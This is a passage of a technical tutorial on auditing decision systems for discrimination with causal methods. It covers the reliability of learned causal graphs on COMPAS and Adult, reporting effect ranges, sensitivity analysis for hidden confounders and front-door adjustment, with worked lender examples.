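In their framework for legal audits, Binkyte and colleagues list three assumptions behind a learned graph. The Markov condition means that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence. Causal sufficiency means that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption FCI does not need. Faithfulness means that independence in the data reflects a missing connection, not effects that cancel out.

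Faithfulness is a particular problem for fairness audits because cancelling effects are among the things they look for. The first section described a bank that approved 70% of each group because geography hid a 20-point advantage. PC would find group and approval independent, delete the line between them, and leave the auditor with a total effect of zero. Opposing effects also cancelled in a few cases in *PopResume*, the résumé study.

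Selection causes the opposite error. At the bank that refused unreliable women, male borrowers defaulted twice as often as female ones, although sex had no effect on repayment. If the data on those borrowers did not record reliability, an algorithm would connect sex with repayment, and the time order would make the connection an arrow from sex to repayment. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) warns that such spurious links to a sensitive attribute can lead to unjustified findings of discrimination.

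### COMPAS and Adult in 2023

The most direct evidence on how much this matters for a total effect is still the 2023 study by Binkytė and colleagues. For COMPAS, they used the five variables and three time tiers described in the previous section, with race, sex and age together in the first tier. The outcome is reoffending as it appears in defendants' records, not the courts' risk score. Where a line was left without a direction, they tried every direction that created no new collider, computed the effect each time and reported the range.

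With age and sex as mediators, the total effect is the whole gap between non-white and white defendants, the 12.5 points given earlier. Treating both as confounders gives 5.0 points, but only FCI's graph allowed that.

The path-specific results were less stable. The study defines *indirect discrimination* as the effect that runs through age or sex without passing through prior offences. Under PC's graph, it was 9.6 points against non-white defendants when race influenced both age and sex. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in their favour. PC and FCI drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but GES and a fourth method designed for discrimination data did not.

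Part of this spread comes from arrows from race to age and sex, which are indefensible. Every graph in PC's class has at least one of them, because if age and sex both pointed into race, they would form a collider that the tests should have detected. The most likely explanation is that one of PC's assumptions failed. Age, sex and race are probably associated in court records because of who gets arrested and charged, and PC cannot represent that kind of selection.

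On the Adult data, the total effect of sex on earning more than $50,000 was 19.6 percentage points under GES's graph if sex influences age, and 15.7 if age influences sex. The effect through marital status and age ranged from −0.3 to 18.4 points across the graphs that PC and FCI allowed.

The same algorithm can produce different graphs from the same dataset in different studies. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) also ran PC, FCI and GES on Adult, with more variables. Their PC and GES graphs both contain a direct arrow from sex to income, which was absent from both graphs in the 2023 study. Their GES graph has no path from race to income. In their FCI graph, the only fully directed path from any of the four attributes they highlighted starts from marital status.

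### Agreement between algorithms

Agreement among several algorithms is only weak evidence that a graph is correct. The algorithms work on the same records and share most of their assumptions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, they may all miss an arrow that is too weak to show up in a small sample.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* applies PC and FCI to the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The two algorithms connected the same pairs of variables, but they found only 7 of the 27 connections in an expert's graph and added 4 others. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% under the expert's graph and +3.2% under FCI's graph, although neither was distinguishable from zero.

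The expert could have been wrong, but with simulated data the true graph is known. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, used 100 records generated from a graph about Alzheimer's disease. In that graph, sex affects a cognitive test score through brain volume, with a total effect of −0.572. Three of the four conventional algorithms, including PC, found no path from sex to the score. GES found one, along with eight others that do not exist, and got the right sign for the total effect only because their effects partly cancelled.

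The study also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose graphs from the variables' names and descriptions. It tried three prompting methods five times each, and the conclusion about sex was wrong in 12 of the 15 runs. The prompting method whose graphs were closest to the truth overall gave the wrong conclusion in all five of its runs, usually because its graphs had no arrows to or from sex. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so this error rate may not apply to them. But any method can get most of a graph right and still omit the one arrow an audit depends on.

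### What background knowledge adds

Background knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate, and Cohausz et al. found in 2025 that it also improves the fairness assessments based on them. Every audit has some of this knowledge, as the 2024 workshop paper that preceded this work shows by sorting the variables into three tiers: sensitive attributes, which no other kind of variable can influence; the outcome, which influences nothing; and everything else in between. The researchers drew samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 records from eight known graphs, 30 times for each setting, and counted correct and wrong arrows as a percentage of the true number of arrows.

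| Method | Correct arrows, without tiers | Correct arrows, with tiers | Wrong arrows, without tiers | Wrong arrows, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill-climbing (a score method) | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

PC gained least from the tiers because it can use them only after its tests have finished. At 1,000 records, the size of the German credit file, the three methods with tiers averaged 62% correct arrows and 35% wrong arrows. A graph of that quality is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but it is a poor basis for an audit finding.

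If the tiers prevent variables outside the first tier from influencing the sensitive attribute, the ordinary variables can be mediators but not confounders. With a single attribute in that tier and no hidden common causes, the total effect equals the observed gap whatever graph the algorithm finds. This assumption is often defensible for sex. For the group that may have learned its language from its district, the same assumption would give +5.4 rather than −5.0 without any warning.

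### Working with a partly known graph

Since 2024, several methods have allowed for some arrows in the causal graph to remain undetermined. Most of these methods train fair prediction models, but an auditor can use the same steps.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, start from an equivalence class and add known arrows, which often fix the direction of other lines. They then add an arrow from every variable to the model's prediction, since the model uses them all. They prove that the result is still a valid partly directed graph and state when it identifies the attribute's effect on the prediction. They also train a model that trades some accuracy for a smaller effect. According to Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, the method requires that no open line touch the sensitive attribute, which excludes the disputes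 that matter most for a total effect.

A 2024 method by Li and colleagues, which Chikahara builds on, drops that requirement by listing every set of variables that could be the attribute's direct causes. Every back-door path enters the attribute through one of its direct causes, so holding those causes constant blocks every such path. The auditor therefore doesn't have to list whole graphs, which Valério and colleagues count at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables. With three open lines at the attribute, there are at most eight sets to try. Zheng, Liu and He (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge*, also learn only the part of the graph around one variable. Their method can use the knowledge that one variable does or does not influence another, even indirectly.

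Chikahara groups variables into clusters, such as all the medical results in a file, and learns arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer tests. The method lists the possible adjustment sets and trains the model against the worst case among them. On simulated data with 45 variables, the remaining unfairness (a distance that is zero when the attribute has no effect) averaged 0.020, against 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' method and 0.052 for Li's, though results varied widely between datasets. On the German credit data, the figures were 0.065, 0.082 and 0.151. Chikahara measured the German credit figures with a graph from earlier work, so their accuracy depends on that graph.

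Valério and colleagues audit existing models. They redraw the training data at random up to 100 times, learn a class of graphs from each draw and repeat the audit under every graph in each class. On the Adult dataset, without background knowledge, the audit pointed to no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When they added a time order, it pointed firmly to discrimination against women, although the learned graphs disagreed more about individual arrows. They explain that the time order ruled out arrows that the algorithm had drawn confidently but that made no sense.

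### A procedure for reporting a range

1. Fix the arrows that are certain, and write down why. Time order, the lender's written rules and plain impossibility (nothing makes a person older except time) are good reasons.
2. Use the data to find which other variables are connected. Delete a line only if the sample is large enough to have revealed the connection.
3. List every graph that fits both the fixed arrows and the data. For a total effect, the possible sets of direct causes of the attribute are enough.
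4. Compute the effect in each, and report the smallest and largest values together with the graphs that produce them.

Suppose a lender has data on many applicants from two language groups of equal size. In group 1, 70% live in a prosperous district and 80% finished school, compared with 30% and 40% in group 0. Within each group, district and schooling are unrelated. The approval rate is 40% for group 0 applicants who neither live in a prosperous district nor finished school. Living in a prosperous district adds 20 points, finishing school adds 10, and belonging to group 1 subtracts 6. The lender therefore approves 56% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a gap of 6 points. The auditor is sure that approval comes last in the causal order, but not whether district and schooling influence a person's language or the reverse.

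| District | Schooling | Fits the records? | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced by group | Influenced by group | Yes | +6 |
| Influenced by group | Influences group | Yes | +2 |
| Influences group | Influenced by group | Yes | −2 |
| Influences group | Influences group | No | −6 |

The last graph makes group a collider, so district and schooling would be unrelated in the whole population and related within each group. The records show the reverse, which rules that graph out. The audit therefore reports a total effect between −2 and +6 points. If old addresses then show that people pick up the language of the district they grow up in, that settles the direction of both arrows and leaves only the third row.

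### When the range is too wide

A range that contains zero, such as −2 to +6, does not establish the direction of the effect. Even if all the values have the same sign, the range may be too wide for its purpose, so the auditor should decide beforehand what size of effect would change the conclusion. For example, the range of 15.7 to 19.6 for the effect of sex on income in the Adult data is enough to determine whether the effect exceeds 10 points. The COMPAS range for race, 5.0 to 12.5, is not, because it includes values above and below 10.

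A range over graphs should not be read as a confidence interval, because more records do not shrink it and its midpoint is no more likely than its ends. Averaging over the graphs does not help either. In Valério and colleagues' method, a draw of the data that leaves the direction of more arrows undecided contributes more graphs and so gets more weight in the average, although that does not make its graphs more likely to be correct.

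A narrow range also doesn't show that the answer is right, because it covers only the graphs that the restrictions allow. In one of Valério and colleagues' simulations, changing the sensitive attribute turned about 60% of a classifier's negative predictions positive. When they forbade one arrow from the attribute, the figure fell below 1%, and the interval was narrow both times. An auditor should rerun the analysis without each restriction that a reasonable critic could reject.

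Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a "Causal Card" to each audit, which labels a finding as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved and records what was left out of the graph. Auditors who report an unresolved finding must state what remains uncertain and what evidence could resolve it. Such a finding does not certify that a system is fair, and they argue that it may justify precaution where the possible harm is serious. They have not yet tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions.

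The label applies to each claim separately. For the lender with two language groups, the total effect is unresolved until someone finds the old addresses. But the direct effect is −6 points in every graph on the list, so the auditor can already report that the lender treats members of group 1 worse than otherwise identical applicants, provided there is no hidden common cause.

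## Hidden common causes: how strong they must be to overturn a finding

The finding that a lender treats group 1 worse than otherwise identical applicants holds only if there is no hidden common cause, and few auditors can rule one out. A loan file leaves out much that matters, such as the wealth of the applicant's parents or the impression the applicant made on the clerk. An auditor cannot measure the influence of something nobody recorded, but can calculate how strong that influence would have to be to change the conclusion, and then judge whether anything that strong is likely to exist. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*.

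Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace the idea back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that a hidden trait could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

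### Where a hidden cause can enter

The most damaging hidden causes are those that affect both the attribute and the outcome. In an audit of race, parents' wealth could be one. If the data do not record it, the estimates of the total and direct effects will include some of the spurious part of the gap. The estimate of the indirect effect is usually biased too, because the auditor calculates it from approval rates that wealth has influenced.

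A hidden cause can also link the attribute to a mediator. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, give a lending example in which the attribute is whether an applicant is an immigrant worker. Race may influence both immigration status and credit history, and various countries forbid lenders to record it. The difference in credit history between immigrants and others is then partly due to race, which biases estimates of the total and indirect effects of immigration status. The direct effect is less affected because comparing immigrants and others with the same credit history is still valid, although the auditor no longer knows how much weight to give each credit history.

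A hidden common cause of the attribute and a recorded confounder does not bias the estimate after adjustment, as long as it affects the outcome only through recorded variables. The standard fairness model therefore allows such causes, and Berarducci and colleagues rely on this in their program.

If a hidden cause influences both a mediator and the outcome, the estimated total effect is still correct, but its division into direct and indirect effects is not. In the steady-job version of the lender's table, for example, the lender ignored addresses and favoured group 1 among applicants without a steady job. Suppose that group membership, rather than the family's region, influences where people live. The total effect is still +5.4 points, all of it direct, but the usual formulas split it into a direct effect of −5.0 and an indirect effect of +10.4. The auditor would conclude that the lender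 favours group 0, when it actually favours group 1.

| Unrecorded variable influences | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute and outcome | Biased | Biased | Usually biased |
| Attribute and mediator | Biased | Only the weights are wrong | Biased |
| Attribute and recorded confounder | Correct after adjustment | Correct after adjustment | Correct after adjustment |
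| Mediator and outcome | Correct | Biased | Biased |

Better records can sometimes solve the problem. Plečko and Bareinboim give examples in which hidden causes affect both the outcome and the recorded confounders or mediators, and refining the set of recorded variables makes every effect identifiable again. At this lender, recording whether applicants have a steady job would be enough.

The problems to worry about depend on the attribute. Almost nothing influences a person's sex, so hidden common causes mainly threaten the split of its effect into direct and indirect parts, at least in a sample free of selection. All of these problems can affect an audit of race.

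If the outcome is the score of a model that uses only recorded inputs, unrecorded factors can influence it only through those inputs. The auditor then needs to consider only the hidden causes that link the attribute to the inputs.

### A formula for the bias

Suppose the file does not record whether an applicant's parents own their home, and that this influences both group membership and approval. Let γ be the number of points by which it raises the approval rate in either group, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of group 1 and group 0 whose parents own their home. If b₁ and b₀ are the approval rates of people whose parents do not, then

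P(Y=1 | A=1) = b₁ + γp₁

P(Y=1 | A=0) = b₀ + γp₀

observed gap = (b₁ − b₀) + γ(p₁ − p₀)

Setting everyone's group does not change whose parents own a home. The share with home-owning parents is then the same value p whichever group everyone belongs to, and the total effect is (b₁ + γp) − (b₀ + γp) = b₁ − b₀. An auditor who takes the gap for the total effect is therefore wrong by

bias = γ × (p₁ − p₀)

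In words, the bias is the effect of the hidden variable on the outcome multiplied by the difference in its prevalence between the groups.

When group membership influences the district, its total effect on the lender's approval rate is +5.4 points. A hidden factor that raises approval by 20 points could explain all of this effect if it were 27 percentage points more common in group 1 (5.4 / 20 = 0.27), for example if 57% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 had it. A weaker factor would need a larger difference between the groups.

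| Factor raises approval by | Must be more common in group 1 by |
|---|---|
| 5.4 points | 100 points |
| 10 points | 54 points |
| 20 points | 27 points |
| 40 points | 14 points |

A factor that raises approval by less than 5.4 points cannot explain the effect alone, however unevenly it is spread between the groups. If the district is instead a confounder, the total effect is −5.0, and a factor that raises approval by 20 points would have to be 25 points less common in group 1 within each district to explain it.

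We can check the formula using the district. Living in the prosperous district raises approval by 25 points, and members of group 1 are 41.7 points more likely to live there. If the district were a confounder and the file had no district column, the bias would be 25 × 41.7% = 10.4 points, which equals the difference between +5.4 and −5.0.

The calculation assumes a single hidden factor with the same effect in both groups. If the factor helps one group more than the other, γ is a weighted average of its effects in the two groups. Several hidden factors can also act together. If their influences add up, three factors that each raise approval by 20 points would remove the estimated effect if each were only 9 points more common in group 1.

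*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes a use of sensitivity analysis at the travel company Booking.com. It notes that analysts either put assumed strengths into a formula of this kind or simulate data and recalculate the effect. Readers of an audit can do a sensitivity analysis without the data by using the form in Zhang and Small's *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026), which needs only the published estimate and its confidence interval. The interval allows for chance variation in the sample.

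A bias too small to bring the estimate to zero can still make a result inconclusive by moving the interval to include zero. With 1,000 applications, the 95% interval for the 5.4-point gap runs from −0.2 to +11.0, so it includes zero even without hidden causes. With 10,000 applications at the same rates, it would run from +3.7 to +7.2. A 20-point factor would then need to be 18 points more common in group 1 for the interval to reach zero, and 27 points more common for the estimate to do so.

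### Hidden causes among a model's inputs

The formula covers one attribute and one outcome, but a scoring model may use many inputs that the attribute influences. Kilbertus and colleagues published the first sensitivity analysis for this situation. They study *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. In their main example, a model predicts American law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. Race influences both inputs, and earlier grades influence the test score.

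1. Fit an equation for each input and keep each student's residuals, which are the parts of the grades and the test score that the equations do not explain.
2. Train a model to predict first-year grades from the residuals alone. If the equations are right, a student's residuals do not depend on race, so the predictions are counterfactually fair.
3. Assume that a hidden cause gives the two residuals a correlation p, and refit the equations under that assumption.
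4. Use the refitted equations to calculate what each student's inputs would have been with a different race, and feed those inputs to the model from step 2.
5. Average the squared difference between the two predictions. Repeat with other values of p.

Unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then increased again. The researchers suspect that a slightly wrong equation caused the initial jump and that numerical problems caused the final rise. At every value of p, the model scored as fairer than two ordinary models, one that used race and one that did not. However, the researchers scored the ordinary models differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair model's, which weakens the comparison.

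With more than two inputs, the auditor has to find the worst combination of correlations up to a chosen limit. Kilbertus and colleagues wrote a program to search for this combination and applied it to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from three measures of satisfaction at work. The results followed a similar pattern.

This analysis is of little use for assessing the main threat to an estimate of a total effect, because its hidden causes link the inputs to each other but not to race. A hidden cause of two mediators can change what the model implies for an individual student, but it does not bias the total effect of race in the whole population.

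### Limiting the odds without naming a factor

A *sensitivity model* limits the strength of hidden causes without specifying what they are. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a common version, which uses a number called Γ (gamma) to limit how far the odds of receiving a treatment can differ between two people with identical records. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden cause. In an audit, the "treatment" is membership of group 1. A related version, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far knowledge of the hidden cause could change a person's odds.

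At the lender, the odds of belonging to group 1 are 600 to 400, or 1.5. With Γ = 1.2, knowing the hidden cause could change an applicant's odds only to between 1.25 and 1.8, or a 56% to 64% chance of belonging to group 1.

Nobody knows how many of the 400 members of group 0 the lender would have approved had they been in group 1. Without hidden causes, it would have approved 76.7%, the same rate as in group 1. Under the model, the 400 may instead resemble group 1 with each applicant given a weight between 1/1.2 and 1.2. In the worst case, every refused applicant has a weight of 1.2, which raises the refused share from 23.3% to 28%, so the lender would have approved 72% of the 400. The approval rate for all 1,000 applicants would then be 74.8% if everyone were in group 1. The same reasoning in the opposite direction gives 74.1% if everyone were in group 0, so the total effect could be as low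 as +0.7 points.

| Γ | Lowest possible total effect | Highest possible total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| 1.1 | +2.9 | +8.0 |
| 1.2 | +0.7 | +10.4 |
| 1.5 | −5.0 | +17.2 |
| 2 | −12.5 | +27.3 |
| No limit | −42.5 | +57.5 |

The lower bound reaches zero at a Γ of about 1.23, which seems to require much less hidden confounding than a 27-point difference in prevalence. The two results differ because Γ limits only the hidden cause's link to the group. Its link to approval can be as strong as the weights allow, whereas the earlier calculation fixed that link at 20 points.

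In 1990, the economist Charles Manski derived bounds like those in the last row. With no limit on hidden causes, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is exactly 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, whatever the data, so any narrower range depends on an assumption.

### Bounds on the direct and indirect effects

Γ models bound the results of setting one variable at a time, but direct and indirect effects involve nested counterfactuals. Schröder and colleagues therefore rewrite each nested quantity as a combination of simpler ones, some of which can be identified from the data. They bound the rest using one Γ for the mediators and another for the outcome, and combine the terms to bound each effect. They then train prediction models that keep even the worst-case effects within a set tolerance.

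The simulated data used to test the method included a hidden cause of both the attribute and the outcome. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing at random.

| Training method | Bounds on direct effect | Bounds on indirect effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
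| Constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

The worst-case constraint worked here and reduced accuracy only modestly. With a stronger hidden cause, the constrained model's AUC fell to 0.52, which is close to random guessing, and a model that predicts almost nothing is easy to make fair. The method that ignores hidden causes kept an AUC of 0.80.

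In the simulations, the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough. The team also predicted prison sentences from a US survey of inmates, but nobody knows the true effects there, so that study can only illustrate the method. A more serious limitation is that the bounds assume no hidden cause of both a mediator and the outcome. Such a cause reversed the sign of the direct effect in the steady-job example, and an auditor using the method on lending decisions has to rule it out on other grounds.

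### Missing people and mismeasured outcomes

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to three other problems that the records cannot reveal: a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest, people missing from the data, and policies of the decision-maker that affect the outcome. They found at least one of these problems in each of 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. In the German credit data, they identified both missing people and the effect of the bank's own terms on repayment.

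The auditor draws the graph, chooses a limit such as "at most 5% of people are missing", and has a program search for the largest and smallest values of the fairness measure consistent with the data. For the observed gap, this can be done by hand. If 5% of each group were missing from the lender's file, each group's true approval rate would be 95% of the recorded rate plus anything from 0 to 5 points. The recorded gap is 5.4 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from +0.1 to +10.1 points.

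Measures that depend on error rates are much more fragile. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data to satisfy *equalised odds*, which requires equal error rates for both groups. When they allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the upper bound on the difference in error rates reached its maximum, which made the fairness test meaningless. An error rate describes a subset of a group, such as the women who earn more than $50,000, and if the subset is small, a few wrong or missing records can change its error rate greatly. Across the 14 datasets, the observed gap in the model's decisions was the most robust measure they examined.

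They also tested the total effect with people missing from the data. The bounds widened in proportion to the missing share, but this result assumed that the value of another causal measure was known. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can make bounds misleadingly narrow, and recommend starting the analysis with few assumptions before adding more.

### Bounds over every model that fits the graph

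*Partial identification* means calculating the range of values that the data and the graph allow. Rho and colleagues do this for the COMPAS risk scores, without assuming any limit on the strength of the hidden causes that their graph permits.

When all the recorded variables are categorical, a hidden variable needs only a limited number of values to reproduce any data and any effect that the graph allows. With four yes-or-no recorded variables, 17 values per hidden variable are provably enough. A program based on this result repeatedly draws distributions for the hidden variables that fit the records, computes the effect under each one, and reports the middle 95% of the results. The graph comes from background knowledge and FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

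In this study, African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high-risk score, which is the unfavourable outcome, and the bounds on the spurious part of that gap were 23.5 to 27.7 points. The study's graph contains no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption and the spurious part has to account for the whole gap. The narrow bounds are therefore not evidence that race does not cause the difference. Plečko and Bareinboim, by contrast, treat earlier offences and the charge as mediators. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could give a different graph. They also argue that the spurious part may still be unfair, because a score can reflect a hidden factor, such as the defendant's postcode, in a way that disadvantages African-American defendants.

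The graph again allows no direct effect of sex. Men were 6.3 points more likely than women to get a high score. The bounds were −5.8 to +17.4 points for the indirect effect and −12.8 to +15.2 points for the spurious part. The researchers draw no conclusion from them.

The 95% interval reflects uncertainty from both the limited number of records and the lack of knowledge about hidden causes, and more records reduce only the first. The interval also depends on how the program draws the hidden distributions, so a value outside it can still be compatible with the data. An auditor who wants the worst case can use the smallest and largest values drawn, as Rho and colleagues suggest.

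### Judging whether a strength is plausible

Someone still has to decide whether a factor that is 27 points more common in one group, or a Γ of 1.23, is likely. In 2020, the statisticians Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed comparing the hidden cause with variables in the dataset. According to *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026), their *robustness value* is the smallest share of the variation in both the attribute and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. A second version gives the share that would make the estimate statistically insignificant.

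A regression of approval on group gives a robustness value of 5.9% for the lender's gap of 5.4 points. The district explains 16.7% of the variation in group membership and 6.9% of the variation in approval within groups. Both figures exceed 5.9%, so a hidden cause as strong as the district would be more than enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

This comparison makes sense only if the district is a confounder. If group membership influences where people live, the attribute produced the imbalance between the districts, so that imbalance doesn't show how unevenly a hidden cause of the attribute might be spread. The benchmark should be a variable fixed before the attribute, such as the parents' region of origin. Many loan files have no such variable.

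*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) makes this kind of comparison outside fairness research. One recorded feature's influence was well above the robustness value, so the paper considers an equally influential hidden cause plausible. It also notes that the calculation assumed the feature's influences on the treatment and the outcome matched more closely than they did in the data. A variable can be strongly related to both the treatment and the outcome and still cause little bias, because the people it pushes into one group may not be the people whose outcomes it changes.

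The main objection to all these methods is that the auditor still chooses how strong a hidden cause to assume. A lender accused of favouring group 1 will argue that strong hidden causes are likely, and a plaintiff will argue the opposite. Benchmarks reduce this freedom but do not remove it, because the auditor also picks the benchmark, and the most important hidden cause may be stronger than any variable in the file. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a finding of non-compliance holds at every strength on a scale from 0 to 1.5, and describes the finding as robust to modest confounding. To judge whether 1.5 is modest, readers need to know where familiar variables would fall on that scale.

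Researchers also disagree about whether the strength of a hidden common cause must be interpretable. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes one view, that the specific reason for doubting a model is unimportant because it is enough that the model may be wrong. Cinelli and Hazlett, like the economist James Heckman, have argued for strengths that people can interpret. The case for interpretable strengths is strong in a fairness audit, because the parties have to argue about them. An investigator can use a survey to check a claim that parents' home ownership is 27 percentage points more common in one group, but a value of Γ alone gives the investigator nothing specific to look for.

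Reporting how strong a hidden cause must be to change the conclusion is therefore more helpful than reporting the result for a single strength that the auditor considers realistic. Auditors should fix the benchmarks before anyone calculates the result. Anyone who claims that a hidden cause explains the finding should have to name it, so that others can look for evidence of how strong it is.

### When the bounds include zero

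Like a range over graphs, bounds that include zero leave the direction of the effect open, even when most of the interval lies on one side of zero. They are not evidence that the effect is zero. Rho and colleagues report a negative direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high COMPAS score, based on an interval from −23.5 to +0.1 points. But when they calculate the direct effect for the whole population instead of for one age group, the interval runs from −0.4 to +9.8, mostly above zero.

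Even when the bounds include zero, their width matters. A regulator who cares only about effects above 5 points could close the case if the bounds were −1 to +2 points, but bounds of −12.5 to +27.3 rule out very little. If the causal graph is also in dispute, the reported range should cover the bounds for every candidate graph.

For the lender, with 10,000 applications and a graph in which group membership influences the district, an honest report could read as follows:

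If no hidden cause influences both group membership and approval, belonging to group 1 raises the approval rate by 5.4 points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.2). A hidden factor that raises approval by 20 points would reduce this estimate to zero if it were 27 points more common in group 1. If it were 18 points more common, the result would be inconclusive. We know of no such factor, but parents' wealth, which is not in the file, could be one. If district influences group membership, rather than the reverse, the effect is −5.0 points.

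The auditor can then try to narrow the range by asking a random sample of a few hundred applicants about their parents' wealth, which would give a rough estimate of both numbers in the bias formula. If that is impossible, front-door adjustment can sometimes identify the total effect despite a hidden common cause, though it requires strong assumptions about the mediators.

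## Front-door adjustment: the effect of age in the German credit data

Back-door adjustment fails if an unrecorded common cause affects both the attribute and the outcome, because an auditor cannot hold that cause constant. Front-door adjustment can still give the total effect if the data include the variables through which the attribute affects the outcome. Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, applied a version of the method to the German credit data and estimated that age changes the repayment rate by about one percentage point, while the observed gap between the same two age groups is about 15 points. The small estimate rests on assumptions that are hard to defend for age.

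### The criterion and the formula

Pearl published the method in 1995, in the paper that also set out the back-door criterion. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, from cause to effect. A set of mediators W meets the *front-door criterion* for the attribute A and the outcome Y if

1. every directed path from A to Y passes through W;
2. no back-door path between A and W is open;
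3. holding A constant blocks every back-door path between W and Y.

*Front-door adjustment* then computes the total effect in two steps:

Q(w) = Σ P(Y=1 | A=a′, W=w) × P(A=a′)

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ P(W=w | A=a) × Q(w)

The sum in Q(w) runs over both groups a′, and the sum below it runs over all values w.

Q(w) is the outcome rate if everyone had the mediator value w. The hidden cause influences the mediators through A, so the mediators and the outcome have a common cause. The file records A, so the auditor can compute Q(w) by back-door adjustment for A. The other factor, P(W=w | A=a), is the effect of A on the mediators, which needs no adjustment because of condition 2. Neither factor requires the auditor to know what the hidden cause is.

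### A third answer from the lender's table

In the lender's table of 1,000 applications, group 1 had an approval rate 5.4 percentage points higher overall but 5 points lower within each district. Suppose that group membership influences where people live, and that the lender looks at addresses but never at group. Suppose also that family history influences both a person's group and whether their parents bank with this lender, which favours its customers' children. The table does not record the parents' bank.

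group → district → approval

group ← family history → parents' bank → approval

The district meets the front-door criterion if family history does not also influence where people live. Group 1 makes up 60% of the applicants.

| District | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Q: approved if everyone lived there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | 85% | 90% | 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 90% = 87% |
| Elsewhere | 60% | 65% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 65% = 62% |

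Two-thirds of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 live in the prosperous district. If everyone were in group 1, the lender would approve 2/3 × 87% + 1/3 × 62% = 78.7%. If everyone were in group 0, it would approve 0.25 × 87% + 0.75 × 62% = 68.3%. The total effect is therefore +10.4 points. The observed gap is +5.4 points, so the spurious part is 5.4 − 10.4 = −5.0 points.

An invented example shows how such a lender could produce the table. In both districts, 25% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 have parents who bank with the lender. It approves all of these applicants in the prosperous district and 75% of them in the other. It approves 80% of the remaining applicants in the prosperous district and 55% in the other. Group 1's approval rate in the prosperous district is then 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%, as in the table, and the other three rates also match. Group 1 has a lower approval rate within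 each district only because fewer of its members have parents who bank with the lender.

We cannot test this account with the records, since a graph of this form can produce any table of group, district and approval. The most doubtful assumption is that the lender ignores group. If the lender treats members of group 1 worse by 5 points and there is no hidden cause, the total effect is +5.4, as it was when the district was an ordinary mediator. If there is both unequal treatment and a hidden cause, the total effect is a different number. In either case, +10.4 is still the part of the effect that runs through the district, but not the total effect.

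If a scoring program makes the decision and the file records all its inputs, those inputs serve as the mediators and condition 1 holds automatically. A hidden cause can then influence the decision only through the inputs. If a hidden factor influences both the group and an input, condition 2 fails; otherwise, the total effect equals the observed gap and no adjustment is needed. Front-door adjustment is therefore most useful when people make the decision, or when the outcome is an event such as repayment.

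Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that condition 1 is the only one of the three that is necessary for the formula to hold. Their proof uses an attribute that affects the outcome by a route outside W, with W unconnected to both. P(W=w | A=a) is then the same for both groups, so the formula gives an effect of zero whatever the true effect is. For the same reason, mediators that differ only slightly between the groups will usually give an estimate close to zero, even if the attribute has a large effect by another route.

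### The gap between younger and older borrowers

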